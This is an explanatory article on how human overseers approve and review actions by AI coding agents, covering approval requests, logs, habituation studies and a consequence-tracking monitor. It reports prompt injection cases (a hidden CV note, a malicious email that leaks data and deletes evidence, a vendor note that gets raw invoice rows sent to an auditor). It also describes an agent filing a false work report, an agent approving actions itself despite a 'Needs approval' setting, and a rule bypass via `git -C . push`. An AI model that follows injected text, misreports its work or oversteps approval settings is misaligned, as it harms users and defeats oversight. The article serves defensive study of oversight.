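# What human overseers of AI agents need explained before and after an agent acts

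## What is an approval boundary, and what records does an agent leave?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. Where a chatbot would give instructions for renaming a file, an agent renames it. Companies now sell agents that write software, operate a web browser or work within a firm's internal systems. Much of what researchers know about supervising agents comes from those that write code, because their sessions leave detailed records.

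An agent with access to real files and accounts can do damage, so vendors keep a person involved. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026. All of them relied on some mix of user approval, limits on what the agent may reach, and written policy, and 15 could stop the agent mid-task to ask a person about an action. An overseer is someone who approves an agent's actions, watches them or reviews them afterwards. The overseer can catch a mistake before or after the action runs, but at either point can judge only from what the software displays and what they already know.

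### One turn of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user types a request. Ordinary software combines it with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends the whole text (the prompt) to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, which requests one action with exact arguments, such as a particular command in a particular folder. The model cannot run anything itself, so the software runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model sends a message with no tool call, and control returns to the user.

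Engineers call the software around the model the harness, and some papers call it the "scaffold". It carries out tool calls, asks for approvals and records what happened. One user request can set off many tool calls. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected 635,886 sessions from GitHub's platform for coding agents and counted an average of 45.6 tool calls per session.

Overseers also need to know that the loop is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material the agent will read to divert it from the user's task. Each tool's output goes into the same prompt as the user's request, so the model may follow instructions contained in a web page or file. A strange request from an agent may therefore come from text that an outsider wrote.

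The approval boundary is the point between the model's request and its execution where the harness holds an action until a person or an automatic check allows it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes three common arrangements. The harness may ask before every consequential action, let the agent act but present the results before anything becomes final, or let the agent run freely and stop it only when there is a sign of risk.

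In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the approval boundary is a documented sequence of six filters. Scripts that the user has installed run first and can block a call. Next come, in order, rules that forbid calls, rules that require asking the user, the session's general mode, and rules that permit calls. If none of these settles the call, it goes to the last filter, where the developer can have a person decide. One session mode approves almost everything. In another, called auto mode, a second model reviews actions such as shell commands and network requests and allows or blocks them. A call that an earlier filter approves never reaches the overseer, so the overseer cannot conclude from a lack of approval requests that nothing risky ran.

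### A command that looks the same in both cases

Suppose a developer asks an agent to tidy a code repository that uses Git, a program that stores successive versions of a project. Git's guide describes the working directory as a sandbox, where people try out changes before they commit them to a staging area and then to the permanent history. Uncommitted work is work that has not yet reached that history.

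The agent finds the folder cluttered after a failed experiment and asks to run `git reset --hard`. According to the manual page, *git-reset(1)*, this discards any changes to tracked files in the working directory and deletes any untracked files that are in the way of writing tracked files. The developer loses nothing if she has committed everything, but if she has spent the afternoon editing and saved none of it to Git, she loses those edits and Git has no snapshot from which to restore them.

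The command reads the same in both cases, so whether to approve it depends on what is in the folder, which the request doesn't show. `git status` is an easy way to check, since it lists uncommitted changes and alters nothing. Claude Code and the harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) both run it without asking for approval.

Harness designers treat the reset differently. The harness in that study refuses it by default. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) prints instructions that tell the model to seek confirmation first and warn that unfamiliar files may be the user's unfinished work. The model may not follow these instructions. Anthropic's permissions page makes this distinction explicit. Claude Code enforces permission rules, whereas written guidance only shapes what the model tries to do. But enforced rules have limits too,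 because they match the wording of a command and don't check what is in the folder. A user who once allowed `git *` has allowed every Git command, including the hard reset, and a rule against `git push` does not catch `git -C . push`. Wang and colleagues make the general point with the instruction to delete all temporary files in a project. Whether that is safe depends on how the project works, so no list of forbidden operations can settle it.

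Forced pushes, hard resets and recursive deletes are rare. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, searched 355,942 tool calls from real coding sessions for these commands and found 1,148 matches. An overseer who reviewed every call would find one in about every 310.

### Who writes the plan, the log, the self-report and the trace

If the developer approves the reset and comes back an hour later, she can read four kinds of text, which differ mainly in who or what wrote them.

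The plan is what the agent says it will do, for example "I'll clear the leftovers, reset to the last commit and rerun the tests." The agent writes it in prose or through a task-list tool such as the one built into Codex. When an agent does both, the two plans can be quite different. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found 535 sessions that contained both, and scored the agreement between the two at 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1. They explain that the task list usually comes early and follows the user's request, while prose plans come later, after the agent has read the code, and cover only the next few steps.

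The log is the harness's record of tool calls and their results. Here it would contain the command, the folder and Git's output, which includes the version now in place. The agent chose the words of the command but did not write the log entry, so Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich can use the log to check everything the agent wrote. But the harness that refuses hard resets by default does not track which files a shell command touched, and its documentation recommends running `git status` afterwards. That does not help after a hard reset, because Git then reports no changes to any tracked file. The log would show that the reset ran, but not what it destroyed, unless an earlier entry happened to list the uncommitted files.

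The self-report is the agent's closing message, such as "The repository is clean and all tests pass." Both claims could be true even if the afternoon's work was gone. Self-reports can also be false. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed to have repaired a database's set-up, but its code discarded every instruction for building the database.

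The trace is the display a reviewer reads, and it usually mixes the log with the agent's commentary. Writers use these terms loosely. Richards and colleagues call the full transcript on GitHub a log, although it contains the agent's reasoning text as well as the tool calls and their results. GitHub's web page abridges this transcript, so a reviewer there sees only a selection of what the harness recorded and the agent wrote. Developers mostly spot-check such material.

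### Six choices in the design of a request

Wang and colleagues sort approval mechanisms along six dimensions. The table gives the range they found in products, research prototypes and plug-ins, and applies each dimension to the reset. In the table, a sandbox is a sealed-off environment that limits what the agent can touch, and a diff is a line-by-line comparison of a file before and after a change.

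| Design choice | Range | In the case of `git reset --hard` |
|---|---|---|
| What the person approves | One command; a batch of related actions; a whole plan; a file change; a wider permission | A command, or a line in a plan such as "restore a clean state" |
| Granularity | Each command; each tool; each plan; the whole session; finer where risk is higher | A grant for the session covers the reset along with everything else |
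| Trigger | Every action; a step outside the sandbox; high estimated risk; a dangerous pattern; a user's rule; low confidence in the agent | A pattern can catch it by name; a sandbox boundary may not, if the repository lies inside |
| Possible answers | Yes or no; yes and don't ask again; approve, edit or reject; graded levels; approval with comments | With an edit option, the overseer can substitute `git stash`, which sets changes aside |
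| Limits on fatigue | Remembered approvals; automatic approval in a sandbox; risk screening; plan approval; one grant per session; no prompts | A "yes" remembered from a day with a clean folder also applies on a day with unsaved work |
| Information shown | A bare question; the raw command; the command with its risk; a diff; an abstract plan; a summary that opens into detail | The raw command gives no sign of uncommitted files |

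Approval fatigue complicates all the other choices. Wang and colleagues estimate that a single request to reorganise a program's login code can bring up dozens of prompts in Claude Code. The most common remedy is to remember approvals, but each click then widens what the agent may do, and users seldom narrow it again. Sandboxing removes 84% of prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic, but it depends on someone setting the sandbox's limits correctly. Wang and colleagues favour risk screening, in which the harness estimates the danger of each action and asks the user only about the dangerous ones. In controlled experiments, a research prototype called RTBAS blocked every targeted attack this way, with a 2% loss of usefulness, but they found no product that had adopted it. Claude Code's auto mode now comes fairly close, although the second model allows or blocks the action itself.

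The survey also found a mismatch between what people approve and what they see. The most informative displays, diffs and plans, accompany file edits and plan approvals. The everyday request is to run a single command, usually shown as one raw line. A harness may therefore show a full diff when the agent changes three lines of a file, but only the bare reset command when the agent is about to undo every uncommitted edit in the project. The survey relies on public documentation, and one researcher classified most of the material with spot-checks from a second, so its description of the options is probably more reliable than its exact counts.

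### What, why, with what consequence, on what evidence

"Explain the action" can mean four different things. For the reset, an overseer might learn:

- what will happen: `git reset --hard` will run in this folder;
- why: leftovers from the failed experiment are breaking the tests;
- with what consequence: today's edits to four files will disappear for good;
- on what evidence: the output of `git status`, which lists the four files.

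The harness can supply the action from the tool call, but the reason has to come from the agent. To state the consequence, somebody must combine what the command does in general with the current condition of this folder. Evidence is whatever lets the overseer check the other statements without relying on the agent's word.

Current approval requests are strongest at showing what the agent plans to do. Anthropic's sample prompt for a shell command shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself, a notice that it requires approval, and four answers: yes, yes without asking again for similar commands, yes with a switch to auto mode, and no. In July 2026 benbrandt proposed a new format for permission requests in the Agent Client Protocol, which agents and the programs that display them use to communicate. A request must include a title and the possible answers, and one about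 a command must also include the exact command and its folder. A free-text description is optional. The format has no dedicated field for consequences or evidence, so an agent can only include them in that description.

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists five questions to consider before approving a command: what it touches, whether its target is specific or a broad wildcard, whether the operation is reversible, whether it could expose a password or key, and whether a read-only command could be run first to get the same information. None of these questions is about the agent's reason for running the command. The handbook also mentions a key the user can press to see an explanation of a command and its risk. For the reset, a general warning that uncommitted changes will be lost would be correct, but the developer would still have to check whether she has any.

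An overseer who wants to know why an agent acted would naturally look at the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. Often only a summary of it is available. Codex receives a short summary together with an encrypted block, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found any such text in only 11.5% of their sessions, where its median length was 40 characters. Even the complete text would help only to the extent that it is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the action.

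Overreliance means accepting a system's output or action when it is wrong. The developer who approves the reset with four edited files in the folder has over-relied on the agent. If the folder had been clean, the same approval would have done no harm. Because the approval looks the same in both cases, an approval rate alone is a poor measure of oversight, and an experimenter who wants to measure overreliance needs actions already known to be wrong.

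## How often do people stop a dangerous action when asked to approve it?

The largest experiment on this question comes from Anthropic, which was measuring its own product. In August 2026 the company announced that new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans would start in auto mode, in which a second model screens actions instead of the user. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change partly with a test comparing the second model's screening with people's.

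The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the request caused no harm.

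The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic adds that the check blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people refused only 6 that the check had allowed. The remaining cells follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
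| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed to pass both the check and the person, together they would have stopped 943, compared with 937 for the check alone. Human review like these testers' would have raised the share stopped by a little over half a percentage point.

### Would people do better if they saw only the hard cases?

People refused 6 of the 116 commands that got past the check, or about 5%, compared with nearly 15% of the commands it blocked. Perhaps the commands the check missed also looked more ordinary to people.

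But nothing marked those 116 commands as hard cases for the testers. Each tester met one dangerous command in a run of routine requests. Someone who gets two requests a day, and knows that an automatic check could not settle either of them, has more time and more reason to look closely. Nobody in the experiment was in that position. The harness also could not have picked out the 116 commands, because it can only refer actions that the check blocks or is unsure about, and the check had allowed them. The published counts have no "unsure" category.

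*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closer to testing the idea. In this independent, preregistered experiment, people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group of 34 had to approve or deny all 18 actions. For a second group of 44, a model let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten to participants for a decision, including all seven unrequested ones. The first group approved 40.3% of the unrequested actions and the second approved 46.1%.

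So showing people a shorter list of more suspicious requests did not make them stricter. The difference between the groups is small, though, and Yan designed the experiment mainly to test a third arrangement. No one saw more than 18 requests, so there was little fatigue for filtering to reduce.

Yan's participants did far better than Anthropic's testers. The group that judged every action refused about 60% of the unrequested ones. The approval requests described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Unrequested actions were also common, at seven in 18, so refusing was a normal part of the task. Either difference could explain much of the gap. The actions were milder too. Of the 34 people in the group, 30 approved a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which the user hadn't requested but might well have welcomed. Without that call, the group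 refused about two-thirds of the unrequested actions.

### Getting used to the question

Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed flat. This looks like habituation, in which a response to something weakens as it keeps recurring without consequence.

Fatigue may not explain all of the fall. People who approve without reading also get through more requests, so the testers who reached their fiftieth request may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic does not report whether it assigned the position of the dangerous command at random. Fatigue during the session also does not explain most of the failures, because testers who had barely started still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands.

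Security researchers saw similar behaviour long before anyone used AI agents. *Trained to Accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) tested versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. *Android Permissions* (Felt and colleagues, 2012) found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions an app requested when they installed it. Responses to web browser warnings were more mixed. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined about 25 million warnings and found that users clicked past 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty encryption but only about a quarter of its warnings about malware and phishing. A likely reason is that encryption warnings were so often false alarms, and people can take a warning seriously if experience has taught them that it usually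 signals a real problem.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from coding agents. They approved 27.9% of these requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell during those months, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient in general.

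Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload is the best explanation, but they concede that they have no measure of code quality. If the agents improved during 2025, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more and comment less. An experiment with planted errors avoids this problem, so Anthropic's result is informative despite its source.

### What people do with their own projects

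Anthropic reports that in ordinary use people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published earlier in 2026, put the approval rate for prompts at 93%. Anthropic takes such high approval rates as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

Overseers who approve 97% of requests could be careless, but careful overseers could approve just as many if most requests were safe. Suppose that one approval request in 310 was dangerous, the proportion of destructive commands that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found among tool calls. An overseer who refused only the dangerous commands would approve 99.7% of requests. If she approved 97%, she would be refusing about ten times as many requests as she needed to. An overseer who refused 3% of requests at random would also approve 97%, but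 would let nearly all the dangerous commands through.

Settings are better evidence, because they show users removing the approval question altogether. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. It says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts with an interpreter such as `python`, but it is unclear whether those are shares of all users or only of users with rules. The interpreter rules are broader than they look, because a Python program can delete a folder or send a file to a stranger as easily as a shell command can. The company therefore treats them as essentially equivalent to allowing everything. In addition, 62% of users had at some time switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of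 interactive sessions began with the checks off.

Not all of this is careless, since a developer whose agent works in a sealed-off copy of a project may lose nothing by letting it run. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 82.2% said they were more willing to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. The more common motive, which also appears in the interviews, is to avoid constant interruptions. One participant complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of having an agent.

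In the same survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher. Yet 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, though this habit did not help Anthropic's testers much if they shared it.

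Developers who review code carefully are not necessarily more careful when approving an agent's actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved seven kinds of agent action without close review. They found that 64% often did so for at least one kind. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, which is statistically indistinguishable from the rest. Code review can miss the harm from an approved action, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

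Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to say they often approved something without close review (70%, against 43% of those who had not). The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more without close review. This correlation, from a volunteer sample, doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless, but it is a reason to doubt that a general warning about risk will make them review more closely.

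### How far to trust the 13.6%

With 1,053 testers, sampling error puts the refusal rate between about 12% and 16%. The larger uncertainty is whether the result applies to real work.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result and published it when announcing the change that the result supports. Its article omits the dangerous commands and the individual results, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious the danger was in the commands it calls "clearly dangerous". The testers had nothing of their own at stake and could have reasoned, correctly, that a command in a throwaway environment would hurt nobody. Developers protecting their own work would presumably refuse more often. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful than usual.

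The planted commands were probably also easier to spot than real mistakes, because the experimenters inserted them without regard to what the agent was doing. An agent that oversteps is usually trying to solve the user's problem. Such cases are harder for the check too. In Anthropic's earlier post, it missed 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a far higher miss rate on tasks that deliberately left the permitted scope or risk unclear. The 89% therefore applies to flagrant commands, and people might also do worse than 13.6% on subtle ones.

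Anthropic's data from real use offer some support. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, a model graded the sessions, and the flagged sessions are not a random sample. People may well keep manual approval on for their riskiest work, which would produce such a gap even if both methods were equally good.

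Nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the tester experiment. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), a software developer who often writes about agent security, accepts the experiment's main lesson that constantly asking people for an "OK" does not produce safe behaviour. He points out that the check still let 11% of the commands through, and he asks for independent confirmation of a separate claim about prompt injection in the same announcement.

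Most people working through a stream of approval requests will probably approve a dangerous command when one turns up. The experiment doesn't show whether a careful specialist would do better on a system she is responsible for. Anthropic allows for that possibility, since it still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on.

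### Do people notice when an agent has turned against them?

Prompt injection makes the overseer's job harder, because the agent that asks for approval may already be following an outsider's instructions. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people would suspect that an agent had been compromised. They gave 303 participants, most of them frequent users of language models, three tasks each from a set of nine. The researchers had compromised the agent in every task. In one, a hidden note in a job applicant's CV skewed the agent's ranking of candidates. In another, a malicious email led a mail assistant to leak private information and delete the evidence.

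Afterwards, participants answered neutral questions about whether anything had seemed unusual. Among those who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure", and 2.7% could describe the attack. A reminder beside each of the agent's replies raised the share who noticed something to 20.0%, and a dialog that interrupted the task when the output looked suspicious raised it to 25.0%.

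Three-quarters of the participants had been confident beforehand that they could spot problems with AI, but they noticed no more than the others did. Technical expertise did not help either. When an agent recommended a malicious software package, none of the technical professionals noticed, compared with 8.1% of the general users. These subgroups are too small to conclude that expertise makes people worse at noticing. Li and colleagues suggest that experts focus on the quality of the agent's output and take its process for granted.

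The paper's numbers should be read with some caution because its description of the method lists 101, 103 and 99 people in the three warning groups, while its results list 183, 60 and 60. It also reports that 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, perceived an attack, which is hard to reconcile with the lower percentages unless those are rates per task. The study also measured suspicion rather than approval, since in most of the tasks people used an agent's work and did not authorise a command. The results are still relevant to approval because an overseer who suspects nothing has little reason to refuse.

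### Not looking and not knowing

The interrupting dialog helped more in some tasks than in others. It raised the share of people who noticed something from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for web searches, but only from 7.9% to 15% for travel bookings and from 9.3% to 15% for email. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. Someone who stops to look can see at a glance that something is off in a letter, but finding an inflated fare means comparing itineraries.

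An overseer can therefore approve a dangerous action because she isn't paying attention or because she lacks information. The developer whose agent asks to run `git reset --hard` while the folder holds an afternoon of unsaved edits could make either mistake. She might remember the edits and know what the command does, but press "yes" without reading the request. Or she might read every word but wrongly believe that she has already saved her work to Git. A request that said "this will discard today's changes to four files" would prevent the second mistake. In the first case she would click past that sentence too, but fewer requests or an interruption that she has not learned to dismiss might help.

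Anthropic's experiment does not separate failures of attention from failures of understanding. If the commands were as obviously dangerous as the company says, most of the 910 approvals were probably failures of attention, and longer explanations would have prevented few of them. The decline over a session also suggests inattention. The many approvals near the start are harder to interpret, because a tester may have read a command and not understood it. Asking testers immediately after an approval what they had just approved would have helped distinguish the two.

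*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the approval request showed a command but not its effect on files. A few reports involved both problems. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but its effect depends on a script that the request does not display.

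Users who have switched approval requests off won't see any explanation in them. But the same study argues that the two failures are connected, because large numbers of uninformative requests drive people to choose "always allow". If so, better information might also preserve some attention, though none of these studies tests that. Consistent with this, Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands, or access to sensitive files, without close review. These developers may be more careful in general, or they may have kept looking because a diff gave them something to check.

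Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, Anthropic now gives its automatic check the repository's current `git status`, which is the information that was missing in the case of the hard reset. The company's sample approval request for a person has no place for the status.

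## What should an approval request tell the overseer?

Whether a hard reset does damage depends on what is in the folder at the time. Other actions are harmful because of something the agent did several steps earlier, which the overseer may not have seen. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) introduces an approval request for cases like this and compares it with three simpler ones.

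In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. Partway through, the agent reads a vendor's note that contains a prompt injection, and it copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. It then asks for approval to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, but the file contains the rows the user wanted to withhold.

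Common advice on approval requests would not help much in the invoice case. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a plain-language summary of the action, such as sending an email to a named address with the attached report. That summary would be accurate, and most overseers would approve the request. The guide also recommends a coloured signal showing how easily the action can be undone, and a panel that opens to show the agent's reasoning and earlier steps. The signal would presumably look the same for a file of totals as for a file of raw rows. The panel might show the crucial step, but that would help only an overseer who opened it and recognised the step.

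Hossain and colleagues call a violation local if the proposed call and its arguments are enough to reveal it, as when the user has prohibited the recipient. A violation is cumulative if an overseer can recognise it only by relating the call to earlier events or to the material the agent used to build the file. In the invoice case, the agent may read the rows and may send the auditor a file, but the file may not contain data from those rows. Highlighting the recipient's address would expose the local violation but not the cumulative one.

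### Tracking what each file came from

To catch a cumulative violation, the software has to track where data came from. In Hossain and colleagues' system, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, one component records every tool call the agent makes, with its actual arguments and effects, and ignores the agent's own description of its work. A second component, the tracker, uses these records to maintain a graph of which files derive from which, where the agent copied them, and who has access to them.

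The tracker follows a simple rule: a new file inherits the ancestry of everything the agent read to make it. Write L(f) for the set of sources in the ancestry of a file f. If the agent writes f from the inputs f₁ to fₖ, then

L(f) ⊇ L(f₁) ∪ L(f₂) ∪ … ∪ L(fₖ)

where ⊇ means "contains at least everything in". So `report.csv` has the raw invoice rows in its ancestry, and so would a renamed copy of it, or an archive that contained the copy. The rule is deliberately cautious. It doesn't assume that the agent copied text from every input, and only ensures that a sensitive source never silently drops out of the record.

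This caution creates a difficulty in the invoice example. The agent has to read the raw rows to add them up, so a legitimate file of totals also derives from them. The software therefore cannot distinguish the permitted file from the forbidden one by ancestry alone. It also has to account for what the agent did to the rows, and Hossain and colleagues do check a phrase like "summary totals only" against how the agent derived the outgoing file. This check is easy enough when the agent uses a tool that only sums a column, but it is likely to be much harder when the agent writes and runs its own script.

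Hossain and colleagues describe a monitor that works out the combined effect of a consequential action before it happens and gives one of three verdicts. The monitor first checks whether it has all the records needed to judge the action. If any are missing, the verdict is "unknown", never "allowed". If the records are complete, the verdict is "violation" when the effect breaks the user's policy and "allowed" otherwise. The researchers present these rules as definitions of what the monitor is meant to do, and claim no guarantee for unfamiliar tools, unrecorded side effects, or ambiguous policies.

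### Four principles for the request itself

The approval request draws on the same records. Hossain and colleagues derived four principles for it:

- Restate the user's intent. The request quotes the original restriction word for word, so that the overseer need not rely on memory.
- Bind the review to the exact action. The tool, file and recipient come from the recorder and not from the agent's paraphrase, and the system checks again if the arguments change after review.
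- Compose the consequence. One statement gives the combined effect of the pending action and the earlier steps that bear on it.
- Keep every claim checkable. Each consequence links to the recorded events behind it, and missing evidence appears as missing.

In the invoice case, the screen shows the user's restriction first, followed by a history of the file and a card with the details of the pending transfer. The sentence "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" appears directly above the buttons, followed by one stating that the approved auditor would receive it. The overseer can open the two events that support this. The request does not label the transfer a violation, so she has to compare the consequence with the restriction herself.

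The first principle assumes that the user has stated a restriction worth quoting. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed systems for letting users control an agent's permissions. In six, users write their rules in ordinary language, which a request could quote. Another five predict the rules from context, so the request would have no user's words to quote. People also tend to set rules that postpone the decision. In Yan's experiment, one group set standing rules for categories such as spending money or deleting something, and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Quoting a rule such as "ask me before sending anything" doesn't help the user decide whether to send a particular file.

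The software must enforce the restriction it shows on the screen. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that under the setting "Needs approval", Anthropic's Claude chatbot sometimes approved an action itself without notifying the user, such as creating an email draft. When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users had no way to decide every case themselves.

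### Do people make better decisions with more information?

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. After two practice trials, each volunteer approved or denied 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions. The scenarios involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement, with workflows of up to 12 steps. The first interface gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments, and the third added the user's policy and a full chronological log. The fourth, the ledger, contained the same facts as the third but organised them around the action's consequence.

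| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Benign requests approved | Comprehension | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Policy and full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, by consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

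Unsafe approvals fell by 30.8 percentage points from the first interface to the fourth. Adding information accounted for 22.5 of those points, and organising it for only 8.3. The study was designed to measure the effect of organising information, so the third and fourth interfaces contain identical facts.

The evidence for the last step is weak. After Hossain and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and scenarios, the estimated change in the share of unsafe requests approved was −7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from −19.7 to 3.8. (Given their model and data, the true difference has a 95% probability of lying in that range.) The interval includes zero, so organising the facts by consequence may prevent a fifth of unsafe requests from going through, do nothing, or make matters slightly worse. The adjusted gain in comprehension, 5.1 points, also has an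 interval that includes zero. The evidence that it saves time is slightly stronger, with an estimate of 5.4 seconds and an interval from 0.1 to 11.0, but it applies only to this fixed set of scenarios. The researchers did not preregister their analysis and describe it as exploratory.

The results by type of violation are suggestive, although the groups are small. People approved 22 of 80 cumulative violations with the ledger and 29 of 80 with the log. For violations that depended on a connection across several steps, they approved 7 of 30 with each interface. This is disappointing, because a ready-made statement of the consequence would be expected to help most with long chains. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too compressed to explain data that has passed through several files. They suggest a small diagram of the file's origins, or a derivation that the overseer can follow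 step by step.

People also approved 10 of 40 local violations with the full log and 7 of 40 with the ledger, even though the request itself contained everything needed to see the problem. Better evidence about history would not prevent these errors, because people sometimes overlook facts that are on the screen.

Organising the evidence doesn't remove the work of reading it, either. On a standard questionnaire about mental workload, the log scored 44.3 and the ledger 43.0, compared with 27.3 for the short description.

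### What if only one request in a hundred were unsafe?

Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, far more than most overseers will see. Suppose instead that 1% were unsafe and people approved and refused at the same rates as in the study. Out of 1,000 requests, 10 would be unsafe and 990 legitimate.

| Interface | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | 5.5 | 83 |
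| Exact arguments | 4.3 | 99 |
| Policy and full log | 3.3 | 124 |
| Same facts, by consequence | 2.4 | 140 |

With the ledger, the overseer would stop between seven and eight unsafe actions and refuse 140 legitimate ones, so only about one refusal in 20 would be justified. The overseer would stop about three more unsafe actions than with the short description, but would also mistakenly refuse 58 more legitimate ones. At the median pace, the 1,000 decisions would take more than nine hours instead of four and a half.

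Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the actions. Preventing one leak of a supplier's confidential prices may justify nineteen needless refusals, but preventing one unwanted calendar entry does not. Overseers who kept refusing that many harmless actions to prevent such a minor error would soon look for the setting that turns off approval requests.

The rates would not carry over well to real work. Volunteers learn to be suspicious when half the requests are unsafe, but overseers who almost never see an unsafe request get used to approving. They would probably refuse fewer than 140 legitimate actions but approve more than 2.4 unsafe ones. Real overseers also know their own work and can ask the agent a question before they refuse. For now, the 24.2% applies to an alert reviewer in favourable conditions. Hossain and colleagues say that future studies should vary the proportion of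 unsafe requests.

### Can the monitor find the consequence?

The researchers made sure that the consequence statements participants read were correct. In real use, the monitor would have to find each consequence itself, and the overseer would not see any it missed. So Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor separately, without participants.

They ran two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on 24 pairs of tasks they had not used in development. One task in each pair contained an attack and the other was harmless. Without the monitor, the two agents caused unauthorised effects in 52 and 58 of 120 attacked runs. When the harness blocked every "violation" and every "unknown", the figures fell to 6 and 7. Each agent also completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120.

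In a separate test on 120 violations, the monitor flagged 107, returned "unknown" for 6 and missed 7. It flagged 95% of the local violations and 86.2% of the cumulative ones. It also raised 5 false alarms on 120 harmless actions.

Hossain and colleagues then removed parts of the monitor to see which ones mattered. It caught only 60% of cumulative violations without the links between files, and 20% without any memory of earlier events. Without the user's own policy to compare against, it caught 37.5% and raised three times as many false alarms. That last result is a good argument against generic warnings such as "this action sends data outside your organisation", which would be true of both the permitted and the forbidden file.

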